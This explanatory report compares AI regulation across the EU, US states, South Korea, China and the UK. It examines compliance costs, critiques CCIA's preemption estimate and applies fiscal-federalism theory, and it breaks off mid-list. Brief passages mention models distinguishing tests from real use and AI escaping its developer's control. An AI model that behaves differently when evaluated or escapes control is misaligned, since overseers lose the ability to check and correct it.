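# Differing AI rules across countries: where divergence is tolerable and where catastrophic risk calls for common rules

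## What does it mean for AI rules to diverge or to be harmonised?

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the law governing how companies and public bodies build, sell and use AI systems. No world authority writes it. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, South Korea has an AI Basic Act, and in the United States, California and New York have passed laws for developers of the most powerful models. A large company that offers a single model over the internet may be subject to all four laws.

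Two jurisdictions (countries, states within a country, or a union such as the EU) diverge when they set different rules for the same AI system or activity. This often costs a company little because it only has to add a notice for users in one market. Divergence becomes fragmentation when one product or compliance programme can no longer serve several markets. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) argues that fragmentation favours large firms, which can better afford to build different systems for different legal environments. A firm may also move an activity to the jurisdiction with the weaker rule, which is called regulatory arbitrage.

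Governments harmonise their rules when they make the content the same or agree on a shared minimum. In a federation, a higher level of government can also displace the rules of a lower one, which is called preemption.

### One model, three countries

Suppose a company trains a large AI model in country A and offers it online to customers in country B. One customer uses it to break into hospital computers in country C, where the company has never sold anything. Four events matter legally: the training, the model's entry into B's market, the customer's use, and the harm.

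Country A has the most control over the training. The company's staff, computers and bank accounts are in its territory, so its authorities can inspect the work, impose fines, or stop a training run before the model exists. California is in this position. Its statute, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above a certain size. Large developers must also manage the catastrophic risks of models they use only in-house.

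Country B's law mostly applies later, once the model reaches its market. *Article 2* of the EU AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based. It excludes research, testing and development before that point, except for tests in real-world conditions. It also excludes systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

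A country in B's position can try to influence how models are trained abroad by setting conditions on entry to its market. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes a report in which the European Parliament called on the EU to bar models from its market if their training abroad did not respect EU copyright rules. The demand has no legal force, and nobody has settled whether such a bar would be compatible with world trade law. But the mechanism would work for other subjects, such as safety testing. Its strength depends on how valuable the market is to developers, since a developer that gives up B's customers avoids the condition and still has its model in A.

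B may also have no legal power over a model between its training and its release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did. It also cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that companies' internal models in early 2026 were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. Whether the AI Act covers such internal use is an open question. The paper describes one way it might apply. If a foreign company runs a model abroad to speed up its own research and sends the results to staff who use them in the EU, the system's output could count as "used in the Union". This reasoning would not cover a company that keeps both the model and its results in its home country.

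The third event, the customer's use, falls first to the country where the customer is located. B can prosecute the hacker and can require the company to watch for abuse. Some laws also apply based on where the effects occur. South Korea's Act covers AI activities that affect the Korean market or Korean users, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* explains (the title uses another translation of the law's name). The EU rule on output is similarly broad, but its limits are unclear. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) gives the example of a risk score that a firm in Lagos produces for an EU lender. The Act may well cover that score, but it contains no detailed test of when someone "uses" an output in the Union. It is unclear, for example, whether the rule covers results that pass through a dashboard open to a whole corporate group.

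Laws can also deliberately exclude some companies in the AI supply chain. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on models developed by others, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Country C has the least power to act. The hospitals are in C, so its criminal law covers the attack and its courts can award damages. But it needs B's police to arrest the attacker, and probably A's courts to collect anything from the developer. The developer was never in C's market, so C cannot threaten to exclude it. C can usefully harden its hospital networks, but only A and B could have made the decisions that might have kept a dangerous tool out of the attacker's hands.

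B's own control weakens if the developer publishes the model's weights (its numerical parameters), because anyone can then download and run the model without going through a seller.

### From identical rules to mutual recognition

Governments can make their AI rules fit together in several ways, listed below from the one that requires the most similarity between their laws to the one that requires the least.

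- Identical rules: the same text binds everyone. An EU regulation applies in every member state, to companies as well as governments, without any national legislation, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) notes.
- A common minimum, or floor: every jurisdiction must meet it and any may exceed it. The EU AI Act lets member states keep or pass laws that protect workers better when employers use AI.
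- Shared technical standards: jurisdictions use the same specification or test method, whatever else their laws require. Shipping containers have standard dimensions in countries that drive on different sides of the road, an example from Faveri and colleagues.
- Interoperability: the rules differ, but one set of evidence can satisfy them all. California's statute, in AGORA's copy, allows a state office to let developers meet the state's duty to report incidents by complying with a federal rule.
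- Mutual recognition: one jurisdiction accepts another's approval or test in place of its own. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of state-sponsored bodies, has this as an aim for national risk assessments, as Faveri and colleagues report.

The boundaries between these terms are not sharp, and Faveri and colleagues use harmonisation and interoperability to mean much the same thing, a simpler set of rules. California's clause can still be distinguished from mutual recognition. It lets a developer rely on a federal rule if that rule is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and if the developer declares that it intends to do so. A developer that then breaks the federal rule also violates California law. California therefore keeps its own duty in force and accepts other paperwork as proof that the developer has met it, whereas under mutual recognition it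 would accept another authority's decision that the developer had complied.

Technical standards often supply the detail that a law leaves out. The EU's AI Act states requirements in general terms, and the European Commission has asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn them into detailed specifications. A system that meets those specifications will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements in all 27 member states. A country outside the EU could adopt the same specifications without adopting the Act.

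Every arrangement on the list saves money for a company that exports AI, but the arrangements differ more in how they affect people in country C. Under mutual recognition between A and B, B relies on A's test, so if that test is poor, B now has a poor test too. Identical rules can also be weak in both countries. C gains only where an arrangement makes A or B take more care than it would have taken alone. A common minimum is the arrangement most plainly designed to do that, provided the minimum is high enough.

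### Four levels at which rules can differ

Two laws can differ in their goals, legal duties, methods of measuring compliance, and enforcement. Agreement at one of these levels does not imply agreement at the next, so comparing the laws' wording is a poor way to judge how far apart they are.

AI rules can diverge in their goals. South Korea's and the EU's AI laws look alike in several respects, but ECIPE, a Brussels think tank on trade policy, calls the likeness superficial. According to ECIPE, the Korean Act combines regulation with the promotion of industry and leans towards oversight after a product is on the market, while the EU Act concentrates on reducing risk and imposes its duties before a product reaches the market.

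Laws that share a definition can still impose different duties, as California's and New York's do. New York's amended law defines catastrophic risk as California's does, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, which analyses the New York text from before the 2026 amendment, puts New York's deadline at 72 hours. The laws also differ in scope. New York's covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* finds no such clause in California's.

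Differences in measurement are easier to overlook. California requires each large developer to describe how it defines and assesses its own capability thresholds, the model abilities that signal a possible catastrophic risk. Another state could copy that section and add one line naming a public laboratory to run the tests. The same model might then pass in one state and fail in the other, even though the two statutes are almost identical. The choice of test matters a good deal at present because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by over 100 experts. One procedure could therefore miss a dangerous ability that another reveals.

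Rules can also differ in how they are enforced. A law that covers foreign companies needs someone within reach to answer for them. South Korea may therefore require a foreign AI company to appoint a domestic representative if, for example, it averages at least a million daily users in the country. The US International Trade Administration, which describes the requirement for American exporters, adds that the Korean ministry in charge continues to emphasise "minimum regulation". A stricter ministry could apply the same text and produce quite different behaviour. Country C in the example would gain little from copying the Korean Act, since the company has no users there.

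### Which harms make another country's rule matter?

Most of the argument about common rules concerns frontier models. A frontier model is an AI model that can perform a wide variety of tasks and is at or near the highest capability of its time. Because that level keeps rising, lawmakers use a stand-in for it. California and New York both count the computing operations used in training and set the threshold at 10^26. California's count includes later rounds of training, and its technology department must assess every year, starting in 2027, whether the definition needs an update.

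Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths. Statutes set their own thresholds, and California's is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The hospital attack would probably fall outside this definition if the customer directed it, however many patients died.

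Existential risk is narrower than catastrophic risk. It is the possibility of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Survivors of most catastrophes can rebuild and write better rules, but an existential catastrophe may leave nobody to do so. Neither California's definitions nor the glossary of Bengio and colleagues treats existential risk as a separate category. The glossary's nearest entry is the loss of control scenario, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. "Systemic risk" also causes confusion, because the EU Act uses it for risks from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, while Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that arise as AI changes human behaviour, organisations and society.

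By contrast, when a biased hiring tool marks down qualified applicants from one group, the employer and the applicants are usually in the same place, and the authorities there can act without anyone else's consent. The harm can still be serious and affect thousands. New York City forbids employers to use automated hiring tools that have not had an independent bias audit within the past year, whatever the rule in Texas or Japan. This changes little when the software runs abroad. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* gives another example, in which a recruitment ranking produced in Johannesburg for an EU employer may fall under the AI Act. The employment law firm Littler warns that the Korean Act may cover hiring tools hosted elsewhere if they affect applicants in Korea.

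Task-specific AI systems are also easier to link to one country. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that their data and infrastructure are typically inside a single jurisdiction. A general-purpose model may have been trained on the personal data of people in many countries, and someone in yet another country may then adapt it for a local purpose.

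A lax rule on hiring software in country A does not hurt applicants in country C, as long as C regulates its own employers. But if A and B have lax rules on AI models that can break into hospital computer systems, C may be harmed however strict its own law is. Economists call this a cross-border externality, a harm or benefit that one country's choice causes in another. The size of a harm does not by itself determine whether one country's rules matter to people in another, since petty online fraud crosses borders every day and a deadly factory accident may stay within one country.

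## How far apart are AI rules in late 2026, and what does the difference cost?

In November 2026 Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks digital regulation around the world, published a comparison of domestic AI rules with nine international frameworks. It covers 1,756 domestic policy developments and 84 rulebooks in 19 jurisdictions, with 935 requirements. Domestic and international rules align on transparency and risk assessment but differ on consumer protection, licensing and prohibitions.

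*The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024), an earlier and smaller comparison from the same project, coded the text of 11 rulebooks from seven jurisdictions with a single taxonomy, so that the same duty would be counted as one even where governments worded it differently. It then sorted the rules into 74 regulatory requirements under the five AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation with mostly wealthy members. It found that governments diverged at three levels. They prioritised the principles differently, they chose different requirements to serve the same principle, and even where they chose the same requirement, the details differed enough to hinder a shared compliance programme.

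The third layer affects how to read the 2026 result, because a national law and an international framework may agree on "risk assessment" only in the sense that both include one. They probably differ on licences and bans because these need an authority with the power to refuse or punish. An international body without that power can still ask companies to publish information or assess their risks.

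Comparing the texts of the rules also cannot show whether a difference requires a company to do an afternoon of paperwork or redesign a product. That depends on which rules each government enforces and when it began enforcing them.

### Five approaches

The EU's AI Act is the broadest AI statute. It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work, and places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems in areas such as employment, education and policing. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, according to Legal 500's *Global AI Regulation* (2026), and the authorities began to use significant enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start the same day. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems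 such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. The technical standards were also late, and the EU did not publish the reference of the first harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management for high-risk systems, until 14 October 2026. Use of that standard is voluntary, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's bulletin *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

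The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. Companies are instead subject to general federal law, agency enforcement, voluntary frameworks and a growing body of state law, some of it aimed at frontier developers. In October 2026, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents in the training and evaluation of advanced AI, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Colorado's governor signed a broad AI act in 2024, then signed its replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original had taken effect. The replacement dropped the duty of care and the risk and impact assessments but kept disclosure and recordkeeping, according to the blogger lockestep1776 in *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*. Whether Congress should override state AI laws is still disputed.

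China regulates AI through a series of binding measures, which Legal 500 describes as a detailed framework combining rules on generative AI with rules on cybersecurity, data, algorithms, content and synthetic media. The measures on generative AI services have applied since August 2023, and rules on labelling AI-generated content since September 2025. China has more national AI regulation than the United States, which complicates the common claim that regulation would give China the lead. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off at the Knees*, an essay on the New York State Senate's website, makes this point and adds that the rules have not stopped Chinese companies from catching up. Those companies may, however, have caught up in spite of the rules.

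South Korea, like the EU, put most of its AI rules into one act. The government promulgated the act in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. According to IAPP's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, it strengthens transparency and safety requirements and offers industry support, including for research. The ministry in charge still favours light regulation.

The United Kingdom relies mainly on existing law and sector regulators. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called this framework "patchy and confused" and asked for a new AI law with an independent oversight body, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure*. The government had hinted at a bill for some time but had not yet published a consultation on one. In October, the law firm TLT (2026) reported that policymakers still favoured practical tools, such as a new risk management toolkit for public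 bodies, over prescriptive AI rules. General law may change first. On 8 October, the Law Commission of England and Wales opened a consultation, running until January 2027, on its proposal to treat software and AI systems as products under product liability law.

A count of AI statutes would exaggerate the distance between these regimes, because older laws also apply to AI. Parliament has passed no AI act, but British employers who use automated hiring tools must still obey equality and data protection law. Legal 500 makes the same general point about employment and anti-discrimination law. Counts of proposals also mislead. *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2026) lists the UK, despite its lack of an AI act, among the six jurisdictions with the most AI laws introduced, along with China, Brazil, Russia, the US and the EU.

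Conversely, rules can differ between countries that share a statute. Italy supplemented the EU's AI Act with a decree in force since 30 September 2026. The decree makes it a crime to omit mandatory safety safeguards or human oversight for a high-risk system if the omission endangers life or public or individual safety. It also gives people who sue over harm from an AI system a rebuttable presumption of causation, so the defendant has to show that the system did not cause the harm. A company that sells the same system in several EU countries therefore faces a particular liability risk in Italy, although the AI Act applies in all of them.

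### The cost of a rule and the cost of a difference

A company operating under several laws bears the cost of being regulated at all, plus an extra cost because the rules differ. Harmonisation can remove only the extra cost, because the company would still be regulated if every country adopted the same rule.

Suppose a firm sells a hiring tool in countries A and B. Meeting A's rule alone would cost it $2 million, and meeting B's alone would cost $3 million. Much of the work serves both, so meeting the two together costs $3.5 million. If A adopted B's rule, the firm would pay only $3 million, so the difference between the rules costs it $0.5 million. If a higher authority cancelled both rules without replacing them, the firm would save the full $3.5 million, but $3 million of that would come from deregulation. A second firm that sells only in A would pay more if A adopted B's rule, because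 its compliance cost would rise from $2 million to $3 million.

The extra cost depends on how far complying with one rule also satisfies the others. New York requires developers to report AI safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, so a developer that meets New York's deadline also meets California's. Once it has built a reporting process fast enough for New York, its extra cost is small. The lockestep1776 essay complains that New York has thereby set the standard for companies in California, but that complaint is about who governs. The essay also contrasts Texas, where a claim of discrimination by AI requires proof of intent, with Illinois, where an employer may be liable because its tool produces worse outcomes for one group. An employer that meets the Illinois standard usually meets the Texas one too.

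Conflicting rules cost companies more. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a US trade group for technology companies, gave an example at a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Some online safety laws require services to verify users' ages while restricting the collection or retention of personal information that could verify them. A company cannot solve this by following the strictest rule everywhere, so it has to find another method of verification, build separate versions or leave a market. Schruers also worried that states would define AI products differently, so a company would have to work out in each state whether the law applies to it.

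Different procedures can raise companies' costs even when the underlying duty is the same. The EU has been considering a single portal for reporting cybersecurity and data incidents under several of its laws. In October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, called for a separate entry point in each member state, with measures to coordinate reports that concern several countries. Companies would have to file the same reports under either plan, but those with incidents in several countries could have to file them in more places under the Council's.

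### Would overriding state laws save $600 billion?

The best-known figure in the American debate comes from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. Six months earlier, Wagener's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), also from CCIA, put the saving at up to $269 billion. Both estimates count both cheaper federal contracts and higher tax revenue.

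| Input or result | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain for workers or tasks using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Extra AI adoption thanks to uniform rules | 20% | 20% |
| Saving on federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra GDP over ten years | $1.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| Share of extra GDP collected as federal tax | 17% | 17.3% |
| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
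| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

The total more than doubled because Wagener changed the forecast of what AI will do for the economy. In May he used a projection from the bank Goldman Sachs and held the gain at $120 billion a year. In November he used one from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, and let the gain grow to $659 billion in 2035. Neither calculation measures what it costs a company to comply with a state law, or how much of that cost comes from differences between states.

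The tax revenue makes up over 90 per cent of the November total, so the estimate depends mostly on how Wagener calculated that revenue. The Penn Wharton researchers project that generative AI will raise US productivity and GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035, as Knowledge at Wharton reports. CCIA uses the official GDP forecast as GDP without federal preemption, and adds the whole 1.5 per cent to get GDP with preemption. The calculation therefore assumes that if state laws stay in place, none of the projected gain will arrive by 2035. Wagener makes a weaker claim in the text, that without preemption most of the benefits would probably come after the ten-year period.

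Even that weaker claim needs evidence. The Penn Wharton brief appeared in September 2025, two months after the cut-off for CCIA's count of 131 state AI laws enacted that year, so states had already enacted those laws when the researchers made their projection. If state laws prevented a tenth of the projected gain, the lost tax revenue would be about $56 billion. If they prevented half, it would be about $280 billion. CCIA offers no study to help readers choose between these figures.

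CCIA's estimate may also double-count some growth. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which produces the official forecast, expects AI to increase growth modestly over the next decade, according to *How will AI impact the federal budget*, by the think tank Third Way. If the version of the forecast CCIA used already included some of that growth, adding the full Penn Wharton gain counts part of it twice. Third Way concludes that AI could reduce projected federal debt by roughly $435 billion by 2035 and raise GDP by about 1.9 per cent. That reduction is smaller than CCIA's estimate for preemption alone, even though Third Way assumes a larger gain in GDP. The two measures differ somewhat because debt also depends on spending and interest, but it would be odd if overriding state laws were worth more to the Treasury than AI as a whole.

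The $39 billion estimate for federal contracts also has problems. Wagener multiplies a 15 per cent productivity gain by a 20 per cent increase in AI use to get 3 per cent, and applies this to about $1.3 trillion of professional services contracts. The multiplication works if another 20 workers in every 100 start using AI. If half of the workers already use it and their number rises by a fifth, only another 10 in every 100 start, and the saving falls to about $20 billion. The 15 per cent comes from CCIA's own research centre, and Wagener assumes the 20 per cent without citing evidence. The calculation also assumes that contractors pass all their savings on to the government.

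As evidence of fragmentation, CCIA counts 1,134 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025, and it warns that every state could go on passing two or three AI laws a year, each in conflict with another state's. Most state AI laws do not regulate private companies, however. *The Patchwork Myth*, a Commonplace opinion piece that draws on a report by the Institute for Family Studies, counts 276 state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025, of which 33 regulate private companies' development or use of AI. The others include laws that fund research or set up task forces on government use. The piece also says that 26 of the laws enacted in 2025 regulated private use or development. If this figure belongs to the same count, most of the 33 date from 2025, which gives some support to CCIA's worry about the trend. Even so, the 33 laws are far fewer than the 1,134 bills, and they do not necessarily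 conflict with one another.

CCIA has an interest in the result. It lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive, and in 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, arguing that it risked fragmentation. This interest is a reason to check CCIA's assumptions, but it does not show that they are wrong. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) similarly describes the number as resting on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, not on an independent estimate.

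Perhaps the largest weakness is CCIA's comparison, which credits preemption with removing both inconsistency between states and what the paper calls "unduly high regulatory burdens in particular states". A strict federal law would end the inconsistency but still leave companies with a burden. The New York State Senate essay argues that the real alternative to a patchwork of state laws is almost no lasting federal AI law. If that is right, much of any saving from preemption would come from having fewer rules, so the saving would give governments little evidence about the value of common ones.

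### What evidence from other services suggests

The OECD has tried to measure the cost of differences separately. For each pair of countries and each sector, its indices of regulatory heterogeneity reflect the weighted share of measures on which the two countries' regulation differs. Two countries that differed on 26 of 100 equally weighted measures in a sector would score 0.26. *Services trade restrictiveness index*, the OECD's description of the indices, treats such differences as a trade cost "in their own right", because suppliers must comply with several sets of rules even where none keeps them out.

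The estimated effects are large. *Services Trade Restrictiveness Index (STRI)*, an OECD trade policy paper from 2016, estimates that services exports are on average 2.5 per cent higher where the score is 0.05 lower, a difference of five measures in the example. The effect is larger where countries place fewer restrictions on trade. One plausible reason is that foreign firms shut out of a market gain nothing when its detailed rules become more like their own. In fairly open markets, the average score of 0.26 has the same effect as a charge of 20 to 75 per cent of the service's value.

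Online AI services reach many markets without much restriction, so if the same pattern holds for AI, differences between AI rules could matter a good deal. But the paper is not about AI, and it covers a period before any of the AI laws above. It also reports an association, and some of the effect may run from trade to similarity, because countries that trade heavily with each other have a reason to align their rules. And the range, from 20 to 75 per cent, is too wide to treat any figure within it as what divergence in AI rules costs.

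Other OECD work is more about how restrictive countries' rules are than how much they differ. *The costs of regulatory barriers to trade in services* estimates the trade costs that policy creates in five services sectors across 46 countries, and finds that they remained high even though services trade had more than tripled. OECD (2026) reports that countries still differ substantially in their openness to digital trade. These figures cannot be used to estimate the cost of fragmentation, because two countries with identical rules could both shut out foreign suppliers.

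Measuring the cost directly for AI would require records of what companies spend on compliance, ideally from similar firms, some selling under one set of rules and others under several. Full records don't yet exist for two of the most discussed laws, because Colorado replaced its act before companies had to comply and the EU's high-risk duties don't begin until December 2027. Firms may have spent money preparing for either law, but that amount could differ a good deal from the ongoing cost of complying. South Korea's act and New York City's audit rule for hiring tools are better candidates for study because they are already in force.

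### Do differing rules favour large firms?

The usual argument is that differing rules burden small firms more because many compliance costs are fixed. A company needs roughly the same legal advice on a new law whether it has ten customers or ten million. If adapting to one more jurisdiction costs $200,000, a firm with $10 million in revenue spends 2 per cent of it, and a firm with $100 billion spends 0.0002 per cent. If the small firm decides that a market is not worth the expense, the large one has one less competitor there. Faveri and colleagues made a version of this argument. *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025), published by the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that established companies with large legal departments can handle many differing state laws while startups with little capital cannot. In the Washington debate, Schruers said that inconsistent rules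 could be particularly costly for smaller businesses and lead some services to withdraw from states.

None of these sources measures the effect, and part of the argument applies to regulation in general, since a single national law also has fixed costs. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, warned in September 2026 of "moat digging" by AI companies that lobby for new regulations while seeking exemptions from competition law. His worry would apply to one federal rule as much as to fifty state ones. Reason conflates regulation in general with state regulation when it treats Anthropic's support for regulation as a warning about state laws, since a company that wants regulation may well want it from Congress.

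CCIA, whose members include some of the world's largest companies, campaigns against fragmentation, but its position is poor evidence on whether fragmentation gives large firms an advantage. A large firm can lose money from fragmentation while its smaller rivals lose proportionally more. CCIA may also object mainly to the strictness of the state laws.

Two things weaken the argument in practice. Small firms often sell in fewer places, so a startup with customers in one state has to follow only that state's law, while a global company has to follow the laws of every place it sells. Legislators also often exempt small firms or set thresholds that small firms don't reach, as California and New York do in their frontier laws and South Korea does in its rule on domestic representatives.

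The claim is most convincing for small firms that sell online in many jurisdictions under rules with no size threshold, especially where those rules conflict. A startup selling hiring software across the United States is one example, because a few customers in a state can be enough to bring it under that state's employment law. The claim is much weaker for frontier models, because the few companies the laws cover can afford several compliance teams.

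## How can one tell which rules need to be common?

Before a government shares a rule with other countries, it should weigh compliance costs, what its residents would lose if it gave up its own rule, and how much harm other countries' rules can do to those residents. Economists who study fiscal federalism, the division of responsibilities among levels of government, have worked on this problem for over fifty years, mostly for taxes, public services and pollution.

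### When separate rules do better

The economist Wallace Oates published the best-known result, the decentralisation theorem, in 1972. Suppose a public service costs the same whether a local or a central government provides it, and affects only the locality that receives it. Then letting each locality choose the level that suits its residents is at least as efficient as giving all of them the same level, and more efficient if residents' wishes differ between localities. This conclusion holds only if governments try to serve their residents. *On the optimal allocation of responsibilities* notes that the classic work in this field assumes benevolent officials.

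The same reasoning applies to regulation. Suppose countries A and B both regulate an AI product, and rules range in strictness from 0 to 10. People in A want a 2 and people in B want an 8. Each point of difference between a country's rule and what its people want costs that country $1 million a year. If each country sets the rule its people want, the only loss is the extra $0.5 million that companies selling in both countries spend because the rules differ. A common rule saves companies that money, but any common rule between 2 and 8 costs the two countries a total of $6 million a year.

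Suppose A's lax rule also harms people in B, and that this harm would stop if A moved to 5. A common rule of 5 is then better than separate rules if the harm exceeds $5.5 million a year. For a common minimum of 5, the threshold is only $3 million, because B can keep its 8 and only A has to move. *Tobin Meets Oates* reaches a related result with a model of public spending in which people care how much of a service others receive. For a range of such preferences, a centrally provided minimum that localities may top up is the most efficient of the systems compared.

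*Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) describes a more general version of the trade-off, a model by Besley and Coate with two communities whose tastes differ. In the model, local provision is better if spillovers between the communities are weak, and central provision if they are strong.

Spillovers come in different patterns, and *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates, 2001) sets out three for pollution. In its notation, Qi is environmental quality in place i and ei is the pollution that place i emits.

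- Local effects, Qi = g(ei). Quality depends only on the place's own emissions, as it roughly does with local drinking water. Each place should set its own standard.
- Fully shared effects, Qi = f(E), where E is the sum of everyone's emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same thing to the climate wherever it comes from. No single place controls its own environmental quality, so a central authority should set the standard.
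- Partial spillovers, Qi = h(e1, e2, ..., en). With acid rain, it matters which places emit and which lie downwind. Oates considers this the most common pattern. Some central action usually helps, but the efficient standard generally differs from place to place.

A biased hiring tool is close to the first pattern. A disaster that harmed every country alike, wherever it began, would fit the second.

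Even a harm that crosses borders doesn't always justify a uniform rule. Oates cites simulations by List and Mason of pollution that spreads between jurisdictions. Separate standards sometimes did better than a uniform one, provided the jurisdictions differed a good deal and pollution was not too high to begin with.

But governments left to themselves seem to neglect harm to outsiders. *Environmental federalism*, a survey of empirical work, concludes that localities ignore the effects of their pollution and resource use on their neighbours, and that the losses are significant. It finds the evidence on how localities enforce environmental rules less convincing.

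### What differing rules buy and what common rules cost

Besides fitting local preferences, differing rules let governments learn from each other. Oates, in *Environmental Federalism*, gives the example of emissions trading, in which polluters buy and sell permission to emit. American states and localities tried several versions under the Clean Air Act. These trials showed that the idea worked and exposed flaws in its design. Oates doubts that the United States would have introduced its national trading programme for sulphur emissions in 1990 without that experience.

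Governments know less about which AI rules work than they knew about pollution control in 1990. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. If countries set their own rules, some can act early while others wait, and each group can see how the other's choice turned out.

Mistakes are also easier to contain when each jurisdiction sets its own rules. Colorado needed no other state's consent to replace its AI act, whereas the EU could postpone its high-risk duties only by amending the law for all 27 member states.

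When a country experiments with its own AI rules, other governments can learn from it only if somebody measures the results, and the experiment is fair to them only if the harm from a failure falls mainly on the people who chose to run it.

Under a common rule, a government cannot change course alone, and its voters lose some of their power to demand a change. Common rules also take time to negotiate. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* draws on the history of other international regimes and finds two main arguments against a central body for AI. Such a body could become slow and brittle, and stringent rules would make it hard to persuade countries to join. Chatham House, a British think tank on international affairs, sees a similar danger in the United Nations' practice of deciding by consensus, which could weaken an agreement on AI until it contains only what every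 country will accept.

A weak agreement does the most damage when it requires identical rules. If A and B in the example settled on a common rule of 2 because A would accept nothing else, B would have to drop from 8 to 2. A common minimum of 2 would achieve nothing, but B could keep its 8.

### Which AI policies gain most from international governance?

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) applies considerations like these to nine areas of AI policy. It looks at four reasons for states to govern an area internationally: cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage, interoperability and uneven governance capacity (some states lack the staff, expertise or money to govern the area well). *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of shared technical protocols for AI governance, illustrates the interoperability problem with an AI system that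 counts as low risk in one jurisdiction and high risk in another, so companies have to repeat assessments.

Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits from international governance in five areas and lower or mixed benefits in four.

| Policy area | What it concerns | Benefit of internationalising |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Companies that supply computing power for AI | Strong |
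| Content provenance | Showing where a piece of content came from | Strong |
| Model evaluations | Testing what models can do | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Recording and sharing what goes wrong | Strong |
| Risk management protocols | How developers identify and control risks | Strong |
| Data privacy | Use of personal information | Lower or mixed |
| Data provenance | Showing where training data came from | Lower or mixed |
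| Chip distribution | Who can obtain AI chips | Lower or mixed |
| Bias mitigation | Unfair treatment of groups | Lower or mixed |

The result for bias mitigation fits the decentralisation theorem, because countries disagree about fairness and most of the harm is local. The result for chip distribution is more surprising, since chips largely determine who can train a powerful model. One possible explanation is that a few countries can control the supply without a worldwide agreement. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold note in *AI regulation* that one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, makes most chips of this type.

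The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the study, concludes that countries should govern the lower-scoring areas nationally or with less internationalisation. But the five high-scoring areas don't necessarily all need a common minimum, because the four factors call for different remedies. If countries only need their systems to work together, a shared technical format is enough. Content provenance is probably an example, since software in Brazil can read a Japanese label without the two countries agreeing about what people may publish. If a country lacks capacity, money and training will help it more than another legal duty it can't enforce. Cross-border externalities and regulatory arbitrage are the factors that give other countries a reason to ask a government to be stricter than it would otherwise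 choose.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

How many countries have to take part depends on how their efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three ways that contributions to a public good can combine. A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped provide it. The participants' contributions are x1, x2 and so on, and X is the amount that everyone ends up with.

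- Sum of efforts: X = x1 + x2 + ... + xn.
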